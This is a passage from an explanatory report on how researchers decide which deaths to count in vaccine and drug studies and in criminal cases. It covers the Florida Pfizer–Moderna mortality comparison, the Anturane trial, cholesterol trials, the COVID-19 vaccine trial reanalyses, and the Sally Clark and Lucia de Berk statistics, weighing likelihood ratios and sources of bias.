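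The method needs a further correction for two-dose vaccines, because people who die soon after the first dose never get the second. In 2009 Farrington and two colleagues published a version that accounts for exposures the event has prevented.

The design does not remove healthy-vaccinee bias completely, because being close to death is not a fixed characteristic. In the example with the 400 dying people, the vaccinated had a death rate of 0.6% in the first month, which would later return to about 1%. A self-controlled analysis would compare these two rates and estimate a ρ of 0.6 for a vaccine that does nothing. Deaths from long-established cancers would dip in the same way, and a vaccine can hardly affect them within a month, so they could serve as the negative control.

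### Pfizer and Moderna in Florida

Comparing two vaccines is another way to reduce healthy-vaccinee bias, since everyone in the study chose to get vaccinated. Retsef Levi, a management professor at MIT, and Joseph Ladapo, Florida's surgeon general, made such a comparison with two colleagues from the state health department. The journal version caused an argument in November 2026. The figures below are from the preprint, *Twelve-Month All-Cause Mortality after Initial COVID-19 Vaccination* (Levi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025), and differ somewhat from the published ones.

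The researchers began with 9.2 million adults living outside institutions who had received two doses of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine by the end of August 2021. They paired Pfizer recipients one-to-one with Moderna recipients of the same sex, race, ethnicity and five-year age group who lived in the same census tract and had the second dose in the same month at the same type of site. This produced 735,050 pairs, whom they followed for a year after the second dose.

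| Cause of death | Pfizer, per 100,000 | Moderna, per 100,000 | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 847.2 | 617.9 | 1.37 (1.32–1.42) |
| Heart and circulation | 248.7 | 162.4 | 1.53 (1.42–1.65) |
| COVID-19 | 55.5 | 29.5 | 1.88 (1.59–2.22) |
| Everything except COVID-19 | 791.6 | 588.4 | 1.35 (1.29–1.40) |
| Suicide or homicide | 12.7 | 11.4 | 1.11 (0.82–1.49) |

Chance cannot explain the first four rows. Levi and colleagues concluded that the results raise concerns about the effect of mRNA vaccination on mortality, and that their negative control, deaths from suicide and homicide, showed no sign of meaningful bias.

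Critics replied that the study cannot show that either vaccine killed anyone (McDonald, 2026, *Florida's Surgeon General Spins State COVID-19 Vaccine Comparison Study*, FactCheck.org; CIDRAP, *Measles elimination at risk*). According to *Let's Talk About Twelve-Month All-Cause Mortality After COVID-19 Vaccination* (vaxopedia.org, 2026), the published study has no unvaccinated group, includes only 17.4% of the eligible people, and does not match them on chronic disease, smoking or obesity.

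Some of these objections are stronger than others. Without an unvaccinated group, the study can't show whether the Pfizer vaccine causes deaths or the Moderna vaccine prevents more of them. But an unvaccinated group would have brought back the healthy-vaccinee bias that the design avoids, and a real 37% difference between the two vaccines would matter a great deal either way. The lack of health data might explain the result, while the small share of people included only limits how widely it applies.

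Levi and colleagues acknowledge this gap but write that earlier research found little bias from leaving out other illnesses. The study they cite, by Altarawneh and colleagues, is about symptomatic Omicron infections, and chronic illness affects a person's risk of dying within a year far more than their risk of catching Omicron.

### What the Florida controls can detect

The negative control in the table is weak because it contains only 177 deaths. Its interval runs up to 1.49, so it cannot exclude a bias of 1.35, which would explain the whole excess of deaths from causes other than COVID-19. The observed split of the 177 deaths is only about twice as likely with no bias as with a bias of 1.35.

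The preprint's supplement has a stronger version of this check. Among all 9.2 million people there were 1,228 suicides and homicides, and the adjusted ratio was 1.05, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.19. That interval excludes a bias of 1.35 for deaths of this kind, but suicide and homicide may not share the bias that matters.

Levi and colleagues had a good reason for choosing suicides and murders. They rejected falls and car crashes because a vaccine that affects the heart might make people faint, the ladder problem from earlier in the report. But although suicides and murders best satisfy the first condition for a control, they do badly on the second, since heart failure or cancer makes a person many times more likely to die but has much less effect on their risk of suicide or murder.

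Their other control was infection with the COVID-19 virus before 20 December 2020, too early for either vaccine to have affected it. Overall, 3.54% of Pfizer recipients and 3.40% of Moderna recipients had a recorded infection, which they call a very high level of balance. The rates look less balanced when broken down by age.

| Age | Ratio for deaths other than COVID-19 | Ratio for suicide or homicide | Ratio for infection before vaccination |
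|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 40–59 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 60 and over | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.16 |

Nearly nine in ten deaths in the matched groups were among people aged 60 and over, and the ratios for both controls are highest in that age group. For suicide and homicide this could be chance, but the interval for earlier infection, 1.13 to 1.20, excludes 1, so older Pfizer recipients differed from older Moderna recipients before anyone was vaccinated. Removing everyone with an earlier infection barely changed the results. That accounts for the effects of the infection itself, but not for whatever made older Pfizer recipients more likely to have a positive test on record, such as frequent hospital visits.

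A hidden difference in health could produce all of these ratios. Suppose 12.5% of the older Pfizer recipients and 5% of the older Moderna recipients were seriously ill, and that illness made people 8 times as likely to die within the year, 3 times as likely to have a recorded infection and 1.5 times as likely to die by suicide or homicide. Even if the vaccines were equally safe, the ratios would be 1.39 for death, 1.14 for infection and 1.04 for suicide or homicide.

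Those numbers are invented to fit, and it would be surprising to find such a large imbalance between neighbours of the same age who had their injections in the same month. Levi and colleagues make a similar argument with a sensitivity analysis. If the odds of having some hidden factor were 1.5 times as high among Pfizer recipients, that factor would have to multiply the odds of death by at least 6.4 to make the result statistically insignificant. Some serious illnesses raise the odds of death that much, but they would also have to be more common among Pfizer recipients even after the matching.

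Czech records show that recipients of the two brands can differ a lot in health when they aren't matched. Voices for Vaccines reports that Jeffrey Morris found other illnesses in 7.4% of Pfizer recipients and 3.7% of Moderna recipients. Steve Kirsch, a critic of the vaccines, had used the same data to argue that Moderna's was deadlier. The difference in illness doesn't explain his result, since it would make Pfizer's vaccine look worse. But the two comparisons have opposite results, with a different vaccine much deadlier in each. It is hard to see how both could be right, so bias probably affects at least one of them.

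Studies of US veterans also give mixed support. Levi and colleagues cite one that found more heart attacks and strokes after Pfizer's vaccine. Another, by Dickerman and colleagues, matched 219,842 recipients of each vaccine and found no significant difference in deaths from causes other than COVID-19. Dickerman's team used those deaths as a negative control outcome, assuming that the choice of vaccine could not affect them. On that assumption, the ratio of 1.35 in Florida measures bias, and the corrected ratio for COVID-19 deaths is 1.88 / 1.35, or about 1.4. Levi and colleagues instead treat such deaths as their main finding. Whether to treat them as a control or a result depends on what the analyst already believes about the vaccines, and the death counts alone can't settle which is right.

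A real difference in protection against COVID-19 would explain only a little of the excess. Recorded COVID-19 deaths account for 26 of the 229 extra deaths per 100,000 after Pfizer's vaccine. For COVID-19 to explain the rest, death certificates would have to have missed almost nine in ten of the extra COVID-19 deaths.

The strength of the Florida result therefore depends on how often such a comparison would go wrong. If 1 in 10 matched studies without health records would find a ratio this high for two equally safe vaccines, the likelihood ratio for a real difference is at most 10, however many deaths the study includes. Hospital admissions and diagnoses from the year before the first dose would be a much better control than suicides and homicides, because neither vaccine can have affected them and they reflect the illnesses people later die of. If older Pfizer recipients had 1.4 times as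 many admissions before vaccination, the excess deaths would need no further explanation. If the two groups had equal numbers, bias would be a much less likely explanation.

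## Excluding unrelated deaths from randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids the main weakness of the Florida study, because hidden illnesses tend to be about equally common in both groups. The researchers still have to decide which deaths to count.

Some researchers count only cause-specific mortality, here meaning deaths from causes the treatment could plausibly affect. Randomisation gives both groups about the same number of unrelated deaths, so including them only adds chance variation. Others count all-cause mortality, which includes every death. They argue that whoever decides which deaths are unrelated can be mistaken or biased, whereas people rarely disagree about whether a patient has died. All-cause mortality also includes deaths that the treatment causes in ways nobody anticipated.

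Counting every death requires a larger trial. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks of a counted death without and with the treatment. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of a P-value below 0.05 if the effect is real. Unrelated deaths leave the difference p₁ − p₂ as it was and make the top of the fraction bigger. In the table, the heart drug's figures are close to those of a real trial discussed below, and the other two rows are invented.

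| Treatment and period | Relevant deaths without and with it | Other deaths | People per group, relevant deaths only | People per group, all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drug, 5 years | 9.1% and 7.6% | 5.6% | 5,300 | 8,400 |
| Cancer screening, 10 years | 0.3% and 0.24% | 9.7% | 117,000 | 3.9 million |
| Vaccine that causes a rare fatal clot, 1 week | 0.01 and 1.01 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 800,000 | 8.6 million |

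Counting every death requires about 1.5 times as many participants in the heart drug trial, which a company can afford. A screening trial would need 33 times as many, and nobody will run one that large.

Counting only relevant deaths can also bias the result if causes of death are assigned wrongly, which the formula doesn't account for. In the screening trial with 117,000 people per group, about 352 people in the unscreened group die of the cancer. Suppose screening is useless, but 70 of the cancer deaths in the screened group are mistakenly attributed to something else. The trial would then show the 20% benefit its designers hoped for. Those 70 deaths are only 0.6% of all deaths in that group, and enrolling more people would not help, because the number of misclassified deaths would grow with the trial.

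### The Anturane trial

In the late 1970s the drug company Ciba-Geigy tested sulfinpyrazone, a gout drug sold as Anturane, on just over 1,500 people who had had a heart attack about a month earlier. Half got a placebo. Temple (2018), the FDA official who reviewed the results, describes in *Data Quality* how the company left out some deaths.

One rule excluded deaths in the first seven days of treatment, or more than seven days after a patient had stopped taking the drug, because the drug could not have been working then. Temple considers this rule debatable but unimportant. The company also removed some patients after they had died, saying they had not taken their pills or should never have entered the trial.

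The last column of the table compares two hypotheses, that Anturane prevents a third of these deaths and that it does nothing, using only how the deaths split between the two groups. Each death has a 40% chance of being in the Anturane group under the first hypothesis and a 50% chance under the second.

| Deaths counted | Placebo | Anturane | P-value | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac deaths as the company reported them | 62 | 43 | 0.058 | 5.5 |
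| With the patients removed after death | 63 | 51 | Over 0.2 | 1.1 |
| With deaths in the first seven days too | 69 | 55 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| With deaths long after stopping too | 82 | 65 | 0.162 | 1.6 |

Nearly all the evidence for Anturane came from excluding nine patients who had died, eight of whom had been taking the drug. If the exclusions had nothing to do with the treatment, at least eight of the nine would be from the Anturane group only about 2% of the time. Temple calls these exclusions "ridiculous".

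Leaving out people who never took their pills can bias a trial, even though a drug can't help someone who doesn't take it. Temple points to an earlier trial, the Coronary Drug Project, in which patients who took their pills regularly lived longer even if the pills were placebos. Removing non-takers therefore removes people with a higher risk of death, and removing them only after they die leaves the surviving non-takers in the count. Defenders of the trial argued that ineligible patients dilute a real effect. That justifies removing them early, while nobody knows who will die or who is on which treatment.

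The trial's most impressive result was for sudden death. In the first six months, 24 patients on placebo died suddenly, compared with 6 on Anturane. These counts are about 21 times as likely if the drug prevents a third of sudden deaths as if it has no effect. In November 1979, the FDA's advisers recommended approving the drug to prevent sudden death.

Temple then went through about half of the deaths, using forms that described each patient's last hours. The company had left these forms out of its first submission. The trial defined a sudden death as one within 60 minutes of the first symptoms, but one placebo patient whose death was classified as sudden had had chest pain for three and a half hours. Two other patients had each had a second heart attack during the trial and then died unexpectedly, a placebo patient 20 days later and an Anturane patient 26 days later. The trial's reviewers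 classified the placebo patient's death as sudden but attributed the Anturane patient's death to the heart attack.

When Temple stopped, the count was 18 to 11, and the likelihood ratio had fallen from 21 to 2.3. He had worked alone and knew which patients were on which treatment, so 18 to 11 should not be treated as the correct count either. But regulators should not approve a drug based on a result that one reader can change that much using the trial's own definitions. The FDA refused approval in April 1980.

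### Hiding the treatment from the people who judge

Nobody outside the company could establish whether the people who classified the Anturane deaths knew who had taken the drug. Many large trials now use blinded classification, in which a committee of independent doctors classifies the deaths. Staff remove every mention of the treatment from each patient's file, the doctors apply written definitions, and another reviewer settles disagreements.

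Blinding makes the doctors' mistakes much less harmful, though it does not make the doctors more accurate. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, of whom 900 die of heart disease and 600 of other causes, and the drug is useless. If the doctors put a tenth of deaths in the wrong category in both groups, they count 870 heart deaths in each group, and the drug still looks useless. If they know who took the drug, and their only mistake is to mislabel a tenth of the heart deaths in the drug group, they count 810 heart deaths in that group and 900 in the other. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

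If a drug prevents 20% of heart deaths, the blinded doctors would find a reduction of 19%. Their errors usually make a real effect look smaller, but errors by unblinded doctors can make a drug with no effect appear to have one.

However, a file can reveal which treatment a patient received. Temple notes that side effects often do, and recommends that different people measure the outcome and ask about side effects. In a vaccine trial, a note about a very sore arm the day after the injection would be a strong hint. Temple's other lesson from Anturane is to use broad categories. The FDA now prefers to count all deaths, or all cardiovascular deaths undivided, because it is much harder for reviewers to reclassify a death as not cardiovascular than as not sudden.

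### Labels in cancer screening trials

In cancer screening trials, screening can affect the recorded cause of death even if the reviewers are blinded. In 2002 William Black, David Haggstrom and Gilbert Welch described two ways this happens. Screening finds cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and a doctor who knows about a patient's cancer may blame it for an unrelated death. This "sticky-diagnosis" bias makes screening look worse. Screening also leads to surgery and other treatment, and if a patient dies of these, the death may be attributed to a heart attack or an infection instead of the cancer, which makes screening look better. This is called "slippery-linkage" bias. Removing the word "screened" from the file doesn't correct either bias, because the diagnosis and the surgery are part of the medical history.

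Black, Haggstrom and Welch compared screened and unscreened groups in 12 randomised trials of cancer screening, using both deaths from the target cancer and deaths from all causes. The two comparisons pointed in opposite directions in five trials. In four of those, the screened group had fewer deaths from the cancer but no fewer deaths overall. In two other trials, the difference in deaths from all causes was larger than the unscreened group's death rate from the cancer, so the cancer could not explain it.

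These mismatches are weaker evidence of biased labels than they seem. Suppose a trial has 50,000 people in each group, a tenth of them die within ten years, and screening prevents 30 cancer deaths. The number of deaths from everything else will typically differ between the groups by about 94 by chance. Even if every label were correct, the all-cause comparison would then contradict the cancer comparison in about three trials out of eight, or four or five out of 12, which is what the three researchers found.

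So the 12 trials do not show how biased the cause-of-death labels were, or that the labels were sound. A trial can guard against part of the problem by deciding in advance to count any death within a month of cancer surgery as a cancer death.

### Violent deaths in the cholesterol trials

Some deaths look so unrelated to a treatment that excluding them seems safe. *Lowering cholesterol concentrations and mortality* (Muldoon, Manuck and Matthews, 1990) pooled six randomised trials of cholesterol-lowering diets and drugs in 24,847 men, mostly middle-aged, who had not been chosen for having heart disease.

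| Cause of death | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 169 | 197 |
| Cancer | 118 | 82 |
| Accidents, suicide and violence | 66 | 37 |
| All causes | 590 | 557 |

A researcher who counted only heart deaths would have seen a benefit that disappeared when all deaths were counted. The cancer excess came largely from a trial of one drug, clofibrate, and it faded with longer follow-up. The violent deaths were harder to explain, since all six trials had more of them in the treated group. The treated group's rate was 107 per 100,000 a year, compared with 64 in the control group. The control rate was close to the 62 for white American men aged 45 to 54, so the control group was not unusually safe.

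If lowering cholesterol either raises violent deaths by half or has no effect on them, the split of 66 to 37 favours the first hypothesis with a likelihood ratio of about 44. Someone who thought the idea far-fetched, with prior odds of 1 to 100, would then have odds of 44 to 100, or a probability of about 31%. Muldoon and colleagues mentioned a possible mechanism, since monkeys on a low-fat diet had become more aggressive, but they asked only for further investigation, which was about right at those odds.

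Wysowski and Gross (1990), in *Deaths Due to Accidents and Violence in Two Recent Trials*, examined each death in two of the six trials, where the split was 21 to 8. After considering which men had dropped out and which had risk factors such as alcohol intoxication or a psychiatric history, they found little evidence against the drugs. Muldoon and colleagues (1991) replied in a letter that the review was incomplete and rested partly on dubious premises.

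The case review may find that a history of heavy drinking explains why a particular man died in a crash, but randomisation should have put about as many heavy drinkers in the control group. If it did, drinking can't explain the 21 to 8 split. Showing that the groups differed would require comparing drinking among all the participants, not only those who died. The dropouts are better evidence, because a drug is less likely to have killed a man who stopped taking it long before he died. Even so, anyone who removes dropouts after their deaths runs the same risk as Ciba-Geigy. The other four trials, which Wysowski and Gross did not examine, had a split of 45 to 29.

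A later review, *Assessing possible hazards of reducing serum cholesterol*, attributed such findings to chance or to diseases that lower cholesterol. Such diseases can explain why people with naturally low cholesterol die more often, but not a difference between randomised groups, so chance is the review's only remaining explanation for the trials.

More trials could test that explanation. *Cholesterol lowering* describes two trials of statins, a newer and stronger class of drug, in which fewer treated patients died from any cause. The largest set of relevant figures is in *The effects of cholesterol lowering with simvastatin on cause-specific mortality* (2005), which reports a British trial of 20,536 people with vascular disease or diabetes. Staff coded the causes of death without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Accidents, suicide and other "non-medical" causes killed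 16 people on simvastatin and 21 on placebo.

On its own, the split of 16 to 21 is about 6 to 1 against a 50% rise in such deaths. Combined with the earlier ratio of 44, the evidence still favours a rise by about 7 to 1. But simvastatin lowered cholesterol by about 22%, roughly twice as much as the older treatments. If low cholesterol itself led to violent deaths, and doubling the reduction applied the 50% rise twice, simvastatin should have multiplied them by about 2.25. The observed split is about 150 to 1 against that, so all seven trials together are about 3 to 1 against the hypothesis that low cholesterol leads to violent deaths. With prior odds of 1 to 100, its probability is about 0.3%. The older drugs and diets might still have had some effect of their own, which a trial of simvastatin cannot rule out.

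The simvastatin trial also shows how researchers can give deaths from other causes partial weight. There were 156 fewer vascular deaths on simvastatin (781 compared with 937), with a standard error of 41, and 23 fewer deaths from other causes (547 compared with 570), with a standard error of 33. Someone who is certain that the drug cannot affect other deaths should count only vascular deaths and estimate that it prevented 156. Someone with no prior opinion about its effect on other deaths should count all deaths and estimate 179, with a standard error of 53. A Bayesian between these extremes, who thinks the effect on other deaths is probably zero but could easily be 20 in either direction, gets an estimate of about 162, with a standard error of 45.

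### Deaths in the COVID-19 vaccine trials

The large Moderna trial had 16 deaths in each half, and Pfizer's larger trial had 15 on the vaccine and 14 on placebo. The combined totals are 31 deaths on the vaccine and 30 on placebo.

The trials had too few deaths to prove either that the vaccines don't kill anyone or that they don't save lives, though people cite these numbers as proof of both. The split of deaths favours no effect over a 50% rise by about 3 to 1, and over a fall of a third by about 4 to 1. As with anaphylaxis, the trials are too small to detect a fatal effect in 1 recipient per 100,000, which would have added about 0.4 deaths. They provide little evidence about lives saved because few participants caught COVID-19 during the trials.

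Christine Stabell Benn and colleagues also pooled the trials of vaccines that use a modified adenovirus instead of mRNA. In those, 16 of about 72,000 vaccinated people died, compared with 30 of about 50,000 in the control groups, a ratio of 0.37. The adenovirus and mRNA trials took place in different countries, with different amounts of COVID-19 and different kinds of participants, and people were not randomised between the two types of vaccine. The results therefore don't establish that adenovirus vaccines save more lives than mRNA ones, although some people have concluded this.

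### Which serious events to count

Serious adverse events, such as hospital admissions, are much more common than deaths, so a trial of this size gives more information about them. Researchers must again choose which ones to count. In *Serious adverse events of special interest following mRNA vaccination in randomized trials* (2022), Fraiman, Erviti and colleagues reanalysed the Pfizer and Moderna data that had supported the vaccines' authorisation in December 2020. They left out events caused by COVID-19 and concentrated on events from a list that the Brighton Collaboration, a vaccine safety group, had compiled for COVID-19 vaccines.

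Two doctors judged whether each type of event belonged on the list, using tables that named the events but gave no numbers. They agreed on 281 of 325 judgements and settled nearly all the rest by discussion. Fraiman and colleagues found 43% more of the listed events after vaccination than after placebo, or about 12.5 extra events per 10,000 people.

The table combines the two trials and counts them in different ways. The participant counts in the first row come from *Efficacy and safety of four COVID-19 vaccines in preventing SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a review of the published trials. The last column compares no effect with the effect size that best fits the data, so it shows the strongest possible evidence for an effect from these data.

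| What is counted | Vaccine | Placebo | Ratio | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with any serious event | 273 | 264 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| All serious events except COVID-19 | 333 | 288 | 1.15 | 3 |
| Events on the expanded Brighton list | 139 | 97 | 1.43 | 18 |
| The same, without the 29 added diagnoses | 104 | 84 | 1.24 | 2.3 |
| The expanded list, without events that needed a clinical judgement | 112 | 73 | 1.53 | 24 |

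The strength of the evidence changes from almost nothing to 18 to 1 depending on which events are counted. Fraiman and colleagues can point out that the events they left out were nearly equal, at 194 to 191. If the vaccines affect only events on the list, this is the expected result, and counting the other events just adds noise. But the numbers would look the same if most of a chance excess had happened to fall among the listed events.

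In *Peter Doshi vs. COVID-19 vaccines, the latest round*, on the blog Respectful Insolence, the surgeon David Gorski accuses the researchers of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. He points to odd choices, such as counting diarrhoea but not vomiting, and high blood sugar but not low. *Moderna, Pfizer vaccines do not show increased risk of serious adverse events* (2022), from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, objects that the researchers created their own subset of events.

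The second objection is weak. Every cause-specific analysis uses a subset of events, and this one came mostly from an outside group's list, as Gorski acknowledges. The odd choices matter less than they seem to, because a doctor who does not know the numbers will make inconsistent decisions that affect both groups alike. This assumes the reviewers did not remember the numbers, which had been public since December 2020. The researchers' reply, *Sensitivity analysis excluding SAEs requiring clinical judgments* (2022), removed every event that had needed a judgement, and the ratio went up.

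Fraiman and colleagues made a more important decision earlier, when they added back 29 diagnoses that the Brighton Collaboration had left off its list because there were too few reports of them. Those diagnoses account for 35 events on the vaccine and 13 on placebo, over half of the total excess. Without them, the highest likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 2.3. Fraiman and colleagues reported this analysis themselves and noted that the increase was smaller. The diagnoses with the weakest prior case had the largest excess, as we should expect from a chance finding, though the pattern could also point to a real effect.

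Gorski's best objection is that the study counted events instead of people. One illness can produce several entries, such as abdominal pain and diarrhoea. The paper gives enough detail to check this for Pfizer's trial. The 127 events in the vaccine group occurred in 103 people, and the 93 in the placebo group occurred in 80. Counting people lowers the ratio from 1.36 to 1.29, which is no longer statistically significant, as Gorski predicted for such an analysis, but most of the excess remains.

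Fraiman and colleagues had widened their intervals to allow for repeated events, and they answer that counting only people would miss the extra harm if a vaccine gave some recipients several problems. The FDA's count for the same trial was 126 people to 111, a ratio of 1.14. The FDA included over 5,600 more participants, many with little follow-up, and used a different reporting period. The two counts differ by 23 people on the vaccine and 31 on placebo. As in the Anturane trial, how the result looks depends on whether a fairly small group is included, although here the researchers explained why they left it out.

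The study also compared the extra listed events with the COVID-19 hospital admissions that the vaccines prevented, which were 2.3 per 10,000 people for Pfizer and 6.4 for Moderna. Gorski calls this comparing apples and oranges. The comparison sets a count of events against a count of people, and the trials took place mostly before the winter wave. If five times as many participants had caught the virus, Pfizer's vaccine would have prevented about 11.5 admissions per 10,000, more than the 10.1 extra events the study attributes to it. Fraiman and colleagues asked for analyses that account for each person's own risk from COVID-19, which would deal with the objection.

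Individual records would settle several of these disputes, since anyone could then count people, group related events and use the same follow-up for everyone. Fraiman and colleagues asked the companies for them in 2022, but one of the co-authors wrote in Brownstone Institute's *The Vaccine Safety Signal the Media Still Won’t Read* that the companies had still not released them four years later.

### When a death interrupts a measurement

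Many trials measure something other than death, such as memory or antibody levels, and a participant who dies has no later measurements. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, covered this in E9(R1), a 2019 addendum to its statistical guideline. Under E9(R1), a death or a decision to stop the drug is an "intercurrent event" if it changes what later measurements mean or prevents them. Researchers must state in advance how they will handle each kind of event. Like the National Research Council's report, E9(R1) does not treat the absence of measurements after a patient's death as ordinary missing data.

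Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to a drug and 1,000 to a placebo, then tests their memory after a year. In each group, 100 frail people would score 40 and the other 900 would score 80. The drug does nothing for memory but kills half of the frail people before the test. The average score is 76 on placebo and 77.9 among the survivors on the drug, so a researcher who excludes the people who died would wrongly conclude that the drug improves memory.

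| How the researcher handles deaths | Placebo | Drug | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the dead | 76 | 77.9 | +1.9 |
| Count death as a score of zero | 76 | 74 | −2 |
| Use each person's last score while alive | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| Compare only people who would survive on either treatment | 77.9 | 77.9 | 0 |

The last three rows are among the approaches the ICH describes, and each measures something different. Scoring death as zero measures memory and survival together. Using the last score while alive measures memory alone, so anyone who didn't count the deaths separately would miss them. Comparing people who would survive on either treatment gives the purest measure of the effect on memory, but nobody can tell which people on placebo the drug would have killed, so researchers have to estimate the effect from assumptions the trial can't test.

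The guideline does not forbid a rule like Ciba-Geigy's seven-day one. One of its approaches is to count only what happens while a patient is taking the drug, as long as the researchers choose this beforehand and it fits the question. Its approaches do not include removing a patient because of something discovered after the death.

If lightning killed one person in each group, the choice of how to handle their deaths would hardly matter. Researchers could even sensibly estimate what each person would have scored had they lived, since they would probably have carried on as before. This is much harder for someone who died of heart failure, because researchers would first have to specify how the person's heart had recovered.

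## Clusters of deaths in criminal trials

When a person is suspected of causing a run of deaths, prosecutors may argue that so many patients, or so many of one mother's children, can't have died by coincidence. Bayes' theorem applies as it does to vaccines, except that the hypotheses are murder and innocence.

### Two cot deaths or two murders

The English solicitor Sally Clark lost her son Christopher in December 1996, when he was 11 weeks old, and her second son, Harry, in January 1998, at 8 weeks. Doctors had attributed Christopher's death to a respiratory infection, but after Harry's death prosecutors charged her with murdering both. At her trial in 1999 the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death, kills 1 baby in 8,543 in families like hers, with affluent, non-smoking parents and a mother over 26. He multiplied 8,543 by itself and put the chance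 of two cot deaths at 1 in 73 million. The jury convicted her.

*Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) attributes the conviction to two errors. The first was squaring the probability of a single cot death, which is correct only if one cot death in a family doesn't change the next baby's risk. The Royal Statistical Society objected that unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death much more likely.

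The second error is to interpret "1 in 73 million" as the chance that Clark was innocent. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) compare it to confusing the chance that a dog has four legs with the chance that a four-legged animal is a dog, in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society.

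Two babies had died, so something very improbable had happened whether or not Clark killed them. Write S for a cot death, M for a murder and E for the medical evidence. Then:

P(two S | E) / P(two M | E) = P(S) / P(M) × P(second S | first S) / P(second M | first M) × P(E | two S) / P(E | two M)

Meadow's number covers only the numerators of the first two fractions on the right. The statistician Philip Dawid supplied the denominators in 2002. He counted 7 murdered infants among 642,093 births in England and Wales in 1997, or about 1 in 92,000, and squared that rate too, because both rates should be treated the same way. By this calculation, the chance of two murders is about 1 in 8.4 billion, so two cot deaths are about 115 times as likely.

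The philosopher Neven Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, objected that Dawid had counted only officially confirmed homicides, when police recorded about 30 a year. Using 30 lowers Dawid's ratio from 115 to about 6. But Dawid had also compared cot deaths in affluent families with murders in all families. Using the cot death rate for all families, about 1 in 1,300, raises the ratio from about 6 to about 270.

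Neither the cot death rate nor the murder rate should be squared, because a second death in a family is not independent of the first. The mathematician Ray Hill estimated that a cot death is 10 to 22 times as likely in a family that has already had one. Plus Magazine gives his rough figures as 1 in 100 for the second death and 1 in 130,000 for both, so in a country where hundreds of thousands of families have a second baby each year, a few will lose two babies this way. Sesardic replied that murder is also more likely in a family where it has already happened, because a parent whose first murder passes for a cot death goes on to look after the next baby. Nobody can count undetected murderers, but we can calculate how often they would have to kill again for double murder and double cot death to be equally probable before considering the medical evidence.

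| Estimates used | Cot deaths for each infant murder | Chance of a second cot death | Chance of a second murder that makes the explanations equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill's | 17 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 6 |
| Hill's, with a lower recurrence risk | 17 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 30 |
| Sesardic's | 5.6 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 65 |

The 17 comes from Hill's estimate, quoted by Cosmos, that 1 infant in 21,700 is a homicide victim. The 1 in 500 is an upper limit from Bacon and colleagues, who argue that flawed studies have inflated the recurrence risk (Patient Care Online, *SIDS Recurrence Overestimated, Researchers Say*). Sesardic's row assumes that 10% of recorded cot deaths are hidden murders and that one cot death makes another four times as likely, the top of his range. On his figures, murder becomes the more probable explanation if even 2% of undetected killers kill again, and he is probably right that more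 than 2% do.

Data on repeat deaths avoid this guesswork. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that a British study found 29 repeat sudden infant deaths in 26 families between 2000 and 2015. The rate was nearly 4 per 1,000 births, more than ten times the national rate. According to Contemporary Pediatrics, 4 of the later deaths were homicides, so there were about 6 other deaths for each homicide. If investigators missed as many homicides as they found, there would still be 21 other deaths to 8 homicides.

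Odds of 6 to 1 in favour of innocence are very different from Meadow's figure, but strong medical evidence could outweigh them. A 99% probability of guilt would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 600. Sesardic points out that both the trial and the later reversal depended mainly on medical evidence. A court quashed the convictions in 2003, principally because of microbiological results that had not been disclosed at the trial. The comparison also leaves out mixed explanations, such as one natural death and one murder.

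### One chance in 342 million

A Dutch court gave the nurse Lucia de Berk a life sentence in 2003, and on appeal in 2004 the judges found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders. Gossip about her childhood and personality had put her under suspicion at her hospital some months before a child in her care died suddenly. Hospital officials then looked back for other deaths and resuscitations during her shifts. The prosecutor asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, whether she could have been present at so many by chance. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) give the data he had in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*.

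| Ward | Shifts | De Berk's shifts | Incidents | Incidents in her shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |

If a nurse works S of N shifts, and I incidents fall on shifts at random, the chance that exactly L of them fall in her shifts is

C(S, L) × C(N − S, I − L) / C(N, I)

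For the children's ward, this probability is about 1 in 9 million. Elffers multiplied it by 27 because any of the ward's 27 nurses might have stood out. He then multiplied by about 1 in 73 for ward 41 and 1 in 14 for ward 42, and got 1 in 342 million.

Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case*, show why multiplying P-values from different wards is wrong. An innocent nurse with average luck has a P-value of about a half on every ward. After 100 wards, the product would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which would look like very strong evidence against her.

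Later calculations gave very different answers:

| Method | Chance of as many incidents |
|---|---|
| Elffers | 1 in 342 million |
| All three wards pooled | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Only the two Red Cross wards, pooled | 1 in 260 |
| Only the two Red Cross wards, kept separate | 1 in 45 |
| All wards, with nurses who differ in how many incidents they meet | 1 in 49 |

The third and fourth rows leave out the children's ward because its incidents had prompted the investigation, so those incidents can't also be used to test the case against her. The last row assumes that nurses' incident rates vary so much that, of two nurses picked at random, one would have at least double the other's rate two times out of three. Gill and colleagues call this variation modest, but the assumption seems generous to the defence. Nobody had measured the real variation, though, and Elffers had assumed there was none.

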